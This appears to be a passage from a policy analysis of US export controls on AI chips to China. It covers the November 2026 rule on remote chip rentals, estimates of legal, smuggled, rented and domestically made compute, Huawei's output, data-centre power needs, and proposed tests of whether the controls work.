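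Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). The current rule, which BIS released on 16 November, targets these rentals. Its main condition is that suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre abroad gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100s (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, tightens the checks on chip factories, and formally withdraws the diffusion rule. BIS maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals, but companies had little reason to think so (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026).

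### Fewer, worse and more expensive chips

Export controls can leave a developer with fewer chips, worse chips or more expensive ones. Legal sales to China show all three effects. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates NVIDIA's sales under each version of the rules.

| Period | Chips | Number sold | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
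| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 and H800 | 237,000 | 155,000 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

After October 2023, Chinese customers bought more than six times as many chips as in the year before, but about the same computing capacity per month. The A800 and H800 had added about 13,000 H100-equivalents a month, and the H20 added 12,000 to 15,000, depending on when its sales began. The world's stock of AI chips grew severalfold over the same period, so China's share of new legal sales must have fallen sharply.

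Chinese customers also paid more for computing power. They spent almost $18 billion on H20s, or about $82,000 per H100e, roughly three times the price of an H100. This comparison overstates the difference, because H100e doesn't account for the memory that makes the H20 good at serving customers. Smuggled chips also sell for up to twice the manufacturer's price.

The Entity List works differently because it can single out one company. If that company's Chinese competitors buy the chips it would have bought, concentration within China changes without changing the country's total number of chips.

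Controls can also give developers elsewhere more chips. During the 2025 memory shortage, chips that Chinese companies couldn't buy were available to others. Suppose, hypothetically, that China would buy 20 of every 100 chips without controls but only 10 with them, and that US companies buy the rest in both cases. Controls would then halve China's supply and raise the ratio of US to Chinese chips from 4:1 to 9:1.

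### How much computing capacity China has

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the broadest estimate, based on customs data. It estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. Customs records capture smuggled goods poorly, so most other estimates try to count them separately.

The next table compares ChinaTalk's estimates, from April 2026, with the estimate of smuggling in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

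| Source of chips | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports (ChinaTalk) | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese production (ChinaTalk) | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled by end of 2025 (ChinaTalk) | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Smuggled by end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Rented abroad (ChinaTalk) | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total available to China (ChinaTalk) | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

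Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's total is about 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of the 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's figures also give about 9%, because they imply roughly 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and Chinese production, in addition to the 660,000 smuggled. The share ranges from 7% to 14% across the smuggling interval. Epoch AI's ownership data gives a lower share, 5%, mainly because it doesn't count smuggled chips as Chinese.

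The estimates share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk took its figures for legal sales and for Huawei from Epoch AI, and both smuggling estimates build on earlier work by the think tank CNAS. Lists of known clusters don't settle the matter either. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's cluster data as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems.

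Epoch AI estimated the amount of smuggling in two ways. It added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000 H100e. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by their likely sales, which gave 700,000. The alleged cases total almost 300,000, but about nine tenths of that comes from two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other involving Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

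The share of smuggling that is detected is the weakest input. Epoch AI assumes a median of about 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%. In about six months of official records, the non-profit C4ADS (2026) found only 56 restricted chips bought by Chinese institutions, and it concludes that its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

Trade records from China and Malaysia provide a partial check on estimates of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the two largest smuggling cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 to 210,000 H100e, close to a third of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling. However, some of these servers may not have contained AI chips, and trade records often disagree for reasons other than smuggling. Some of the chips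 may also be the same ones as in the Megaspeed case.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Customs data record a chip in Malaysia as Malaysian, even if a Chinese developer uses it. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to train AI models there on NVIDIA chips, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Fortune (2025). They planned to bring the finished models home.

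ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's computing capacity in November 2026. It puts the share at a third, or about 1.2 million H100e, for large clusters suitable for frontier training. That is roughly what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. If 1.2 million is a fifth of the total, China had about 6 million H100e, twice ChinaTalk's estimate in April. ChinaTalk changed its model after April, so the difference is a poor measure of growth.

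ChinaTalk doubted in April that Chinese developers could use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data from China. This objection seems weak, because the heavy data traffic during training is between chips at the site, and engineers can carry the training data there. Six leading models from four Chinese developers also show signs of training on Blackwell chips, according to an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI. The developers could only have rented those chips or obtained smuggled ones.

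Rented capacity is easier to observe than smuggled chips. Sites with probable Chinese tenants in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026. Three sites in Johor account for 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Satellite images can therefore show much of what happens to this market under the new rule.

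The rule's effect depends on enforcement. ChinaTalk calculates that stopping 10% of Chinese rentals would delay the growth of China's frontier computing capacity by a little over a month by the end of 2028. A delay of six months, the figure in the article's title, would therefore require stopping somewhat more than half of them. The rule exempts chips used only for commercial recommendation systems. ByteDance, which runs a very large one, is probably the largest customer of the company behind the two biggest Johor sites. The rule also doesn't yet cover Chinese companies that rent in the United States.

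### Can Huawei fill the gap?

Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, almost twice as many as in 2025. Those chips would amount to 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), compared with 23 million for NVIDIA. Huawei's total would be less than 4% of NVIDIA's, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals.

Much of Huawei's output depends on foreign memory. About 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips use high-bandwidth memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before a December 2024 export control or smuggled in later. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and only 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028.

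The case that controls work rests mainly on these numbers. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the US think tank Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), argues that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's projections support this, since they have Huawei producing about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, and an H200 counts as one H100e. But CFR also claims that Huawei wouldn't reach half of NVIDIA's output even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. That looks much too strong, because a hundred times Epoch AI's 2026 figure for Huawei would be 88 million H100e, close to what Epoch AI projects for NVIDIA in 2028.

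Opponents argue that controls push Chinese companies to develop their own chips faster. MERICS, a German research institute on China, says Beijing has made domestic capability a top priority when faced with the controls. Controls would most plausibly speed up development by improving the software for Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes this software as bug-prone and badly documented, and therefore predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips. But controls force more of them to use Huawei's chips, which gives Huawei the feedback it needs to fix those problems.

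Market shares are poor evidence for this argument. TrendForce's *Geopolitical Tensions Fuel a Wave of AI Chip Independence* (2025) forecast that imported chips would fall from 63% to about 42% of China's AI server market in 2025, while Chinese chipmakers' share would rise to 40%. Domestic chips gain share when imports fall, even if domestic production doesn't grow. A Huawei executive's claim that Chinese chip companies have largely overcome the controls (Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*) is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, and Huawei has an interest in making it.

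Both sides could be right over different periods. Controls may deprive China of a lot of computing capacity this decade and still leave it with a stronger chip industry in the next. Growth in Chinese production would show that the controls sped up domestic supply only if it was faster than it would have been without them, and Beijing was likely to subsidise production in either case.

### Plenty of power, few chips

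Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows how weaker chips raise the power needed. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates 81,000 H100e on 170 MW of IT power, or about 480 H100e per megawatt. In the same month, Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 had 1.112 million H100e on 946 MW, or about 1,180 per megawatt. Horinger therefore needs about two and a half times as much power for the same peak computing speed.

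A run of Grok 4's size needs about 146,000 H100e for 100 days at 40% utilisation. This would take 124 MW of IT power with Colossus 2's mix of chips and 306 MW with Horinger's. At $60 per megawatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost about $26 million, a small part of the run's total cost. A country that can supply 300 MW without much trouble can tolerate this disadvantage. In Texas or Virginia, using Horinger's mix would mean requesting much more power from the grid.

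Horinger could do the run by itself in about 180 days. Epoch AI considers runs longer than nine months uneconomic, and this one would take over 340 days if Horinger achieved only the 21% utilisation of Reflection's Beam. Poor software could therefore make the run impractical. It is also unclear whether one developer could have the whole site.

The power penalty will probably grow. Epoch AI expects a building at Horinger to open in February 2028 and add 37,000 H100e for 135 MW, or about 270 H100e per megawatt. It projects about 2,570 per megawatt for the Stargate site in Shackelford County. If the penalty does grow, China's lead in building power would give it less of an advantage each year.

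The construction history at Horinger is consistent with a chip shortage but doesn't prove one. One building was complete in February 2025 except for some cooling towers, but Epoch AI counts it as operating only from May 2026. Huawei may have been waiting for chips, or the cooling equipment may have been late.

In July 2026 Bloomberg reported on a 1 GW site for Z.ai. At Horinger's ratio, 1 GW of IT power would run about 480,000 H100e, more than half of Huawei's output for the year. At Epoch AI's typical cost per gigawatt, the site would cost about $38 billion, while Z.ai spent $216 million on research computing in the year to mid-2025. The power is the most believable part of the plan, so evidence of who is paying and which chips are on order would be much more informative than the gigawatt figure.

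Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. The claim is plausible in terms of capacity. The chips would amount to about 17,000 to 38,000 H100e, depending on which of Huawei's 2025 chips they most resemble. At 20% utilisation, they could perform 3e25 to 6.5e25 FLOP in 100 days, up to about an eighth of the total used to train Grok 4.

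The number of parameters doesn't show that Meituan did a run of that size. If 40 billion of the trillion parameters were active and the model trained on 30 trillion tokens (both invented numbers), training would have taken 7e24 FLOP, below even the EU threshold. DeepSeek, by contrast, couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to NVIDIA. If true, Meituan's claim is good evidence that Chinese chips can train large models, but weak evidence that they can train frontier ones.

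### What the gaps in capability and computing can show

A small gap between the best American and Chinese models doesn't show that controls have failed. Heffernan cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that the United States has about 16 times as much computing capacity for training as China but leads in capability by only about 6.5 months. The institute calculates that the lead would be 13 months if Chinese developers didn't train their models on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation.

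Even if controls greatly reduced China's relative computing capacity, they would lengthen that lead only slightly. Suppose they halved that capacity, raising the US advantage from eightfold to sixteenfold. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the advantage, controls would have lengthened it from 9.8 to 13 months before accounting for distillation. Distillation would have halved those figures to 4.9 and 6.5 months, so controls would have added only 1.6 months. That is too little to detect in benchmark scores, but the lost capacity could still limit how many customers Chinese developers can serve.

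A large gap in computing is equally weak evidence that controls caused it. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five largest US companies will spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, against $102 billion for China's major companies. The ratio is 7.5, close to the ratio of 7.2 between the two countries' shares of computing since 2022, so differences in spending could account for the whole gap. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) finds that export controls limit Chinese developers, but that wasteful allocation of chips within China does too. It also notes that private investment is lower in China than in the United States.

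However, Chinese companies may be spending less because they can't buy the chips they want. Licence applications suggest this is true of the largest ones. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned every application without a decision. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, those chips would have cost $28–34 billion, about a third of the projected spending by China's major companies. Even if the applications were partly speculative, the two companies could evidently afford far more chips than they could get.

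In China, export controls are more likely to limit the largest companies than the start-ups, which lack the capital for frontier training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost more than twice what Z.ai, one of the start-ups, spent on all its research computing in a year. Z.ai couldn't have afforded that run even with unrestricted access to NVIDIA's chips.

China's own import limits also make the effect of US export controls harder to measure. NVIDIA sold no H20s in China in the quarter to July 2025, for most of which the US restriction was in force. After the United States lifted it, sales were low at least partly because of Beijing's limits. Any estimate of the controls' effect has to treat these periods separately.

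### Tests with dates attached

The simplest test is to look for abrupt changes in chip shipments when the rules change. TrendForce (2025) cites a report that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia surged in December 2023, two months after BIS tightened its rules. Smuggling also seems to have increased when the H20 restriction began, with over $1 billion of chips reaching China between April and July 2025, according to the *Financial Times*. These changes show that controls altered the routes by which chips reached Chinese users, but not how much the total fell.

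Buying ahead of a control makes these breaks harder to see. One Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025, just before the H20 restriction. Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory is a larger example. The full effect of the December 2024 control on memory should appear in Huawei's output only after that stockpile runs out. If Huawei's production keeps growing quickly in 2027 without foreign memory, the control was weaker than Epoch AI believes.

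The November 2026 rule offers the best test so far. Existing providers have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain licences. Before the rule, sites in Johor and Batam with Chinese tenants were adding around 70,000 H100e a month. A researcher could compare their growth with that of US-owned sites in the region that have no Chinese tenants, using the same method as for Texas. Other Malaysian sites would be a poor comparison because they now need licences too. The comparison should start no later than October, because Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, before BIS released the rule.

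Comparing Chinese developers that are on the Entity List with those that are not would isolate the list's effect. Z.ai has been on it since January 2025, while its competitor MiniMax is not. Both publish accounts, so researchers could track how much each spends on computing every year and how much computing power it gets for the money. Two companies are a very small sample, and the United States tends to blacklist companies that already look strong, so simply comparing their size would be misleading. The new rental rule applies to both, so if the list had put Z.ai at a disadvantage in renting computing power abroad, the difference between the two should shrink in 2027.

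Another measure is the number of Chinese developers whose largest known training run used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest known run anywhere. None qualified on Epoch AI's June 2025 list, although ByteDance, Huawei and Z.ai each had a model above 1e25 FLOP. A run a tenth the size of GPT-6 Astra's estimated total needs about 25,000 H100s for 100 days. That is 1.4% of the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counts in China, so a national shortage of chips can't fully explain why no developer qualified. The chips may be in clusters that are too small or in use for other work, or developers may have kept larger runs secret. If Chinese developers reach the threshold while they can rent chips abroad and fall below it after February 2027, export controls would be the most likely reason.

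Concentration among Chinese developers could rise or fall. It could rise because ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have exceptions from Beijing's import limits and enough money to rent abroad, while small developers may have to buy on the grey market. But the companies that rent the most also lose the most capacity under the rental rule, which would reduce concentration. Nobody has published each Chinese developer's share of the computing capacity in use, so an HHI can't be calculated for them yet.

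Concentration among Chinese chipmakers is easier to measure. Huawei accounts for about 77% of the 904,000 H100e that ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese producers, and the HHI across those producers is about 6,100, an effective number of 1.6. Huawei also trains its own models, so the more export controls push other Chinese developers towards domestic chips, the more they will depend on a competitor for their supply. If Huawei's models gain ground in China while developers without an offshore supply fall behind, export controls will have concentrated Chinese AI development, even if China's total computing capacity keeps growing.
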